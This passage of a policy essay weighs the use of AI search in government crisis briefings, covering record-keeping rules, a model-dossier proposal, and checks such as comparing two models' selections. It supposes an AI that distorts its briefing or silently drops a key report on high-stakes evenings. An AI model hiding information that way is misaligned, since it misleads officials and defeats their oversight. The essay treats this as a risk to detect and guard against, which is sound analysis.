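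ICD 206 requires intelligence agencies to keep, for at least a year, a copy of any cited source that might otherwise disappear. That seems to include a chatbot's answer if the analyst cites it. A year is enough for an inquiry that starts promptly, but not for one like Hanyok's, which found the missing Tonkin intercepts in decades-old files.

An agency also has to record which system it was using. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system involved in an official action, documenting its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. The proposal concerns ordinary administrative decisions, not military ones, but the same problem could arise in both. An update might move the maintenance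 note from 30th to 700th in a briefing system's ranking, and investigators could establish this only if they could run both versions, an option METR lacked with OpenAI's internal model.

### The cost of using less AI

The simplest way to avoid a distorted AI briefing is to do without one, but that also harms people. The maintenance note was hard to find before any AI was involved. Ten officials reading at thirty seconds a report would get through 1,200 reports in an hour, which gives them a 30% chance of finding the note. Suppose an AI, when working normally, places the note among its top 40 reports 80% of the time, and something distorts its work on one evening in 100. Even if the AI always hides the note on that evening, the note still reaches the top 40 about 79% of the time overall.

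This comparison makes the AI look better than it is, because an official who has read only part of the archive knows that the picture is incomplete, while a polished page from the AI can make the minister confident and wrong. The page may also be distorted on the evenings when the most is at stake. But a government that stopped using AI search altogether would likely miss more warnings, and no evidence so far suggests that distortion is common enough to justify giving it up.

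Hughes and colleagues go further, arguing that British analysts who choose not to use AI risk breaching their professional standard of comprehensive coverage, because AI can detect patterns in more data than any staff could read. They also warn that an AI tuned to familiar patterns will repeatedly search the same data and miss the rest. A wider search could have helped at Minab, where an AI with access to both databases might have connected the analysts' 2019 observation with the outdated record.

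AI can also help counter human bias. If the minister expects hackers, an aide can ask a model to list every report that fits a technical fault better than an attack. Caputo similarly argues that courts and legislatures could use AI to search large official records and identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) reports that Wayne McCool, a former intelligence executive, predicted at a University of Virginia conference in April 2026 that AI would help analysts with confidence levels if experts integrated it properly. Another panellist, Rebecca Hersman, said that AI tends not to indicate when it lacks an answer, which would make its help with confidence levels less reliable.

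The reports an AI removes are harder to check than the ones it adds. An aide can open and judge the maintenance note in thirty seconds if the AI flags it, but if the AI removes it, nobody knows there is anything to judge. A ministry can therefore let AI add freely to a list produced by fixed search rules, and keep closer control over what it cuts. This doesn't remove the problem, because someone or something must still reduce the list to one page.

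Banning the official system might not stop leaders from using AI. Hersman warned that leaders who grow frustrated with intelligence whose sources and methods they can't see may turn to their own chatbots. A minister who did so during the blackout would have an AI intermediary with no archive, no challenger and no record of what the minister asked it.

These checks can delay the response to a real attack, but several people can make them at once. In the British timetable, the picture is finished an hour before the meeting. One aide could open the 12 sources in 24 minutes while another compared two models' selections in 15 minutes and a third spent 20 minutes on the phone. A missile warning leaves time only to glance at separate instruments, which must already be in place and independent of the AI.
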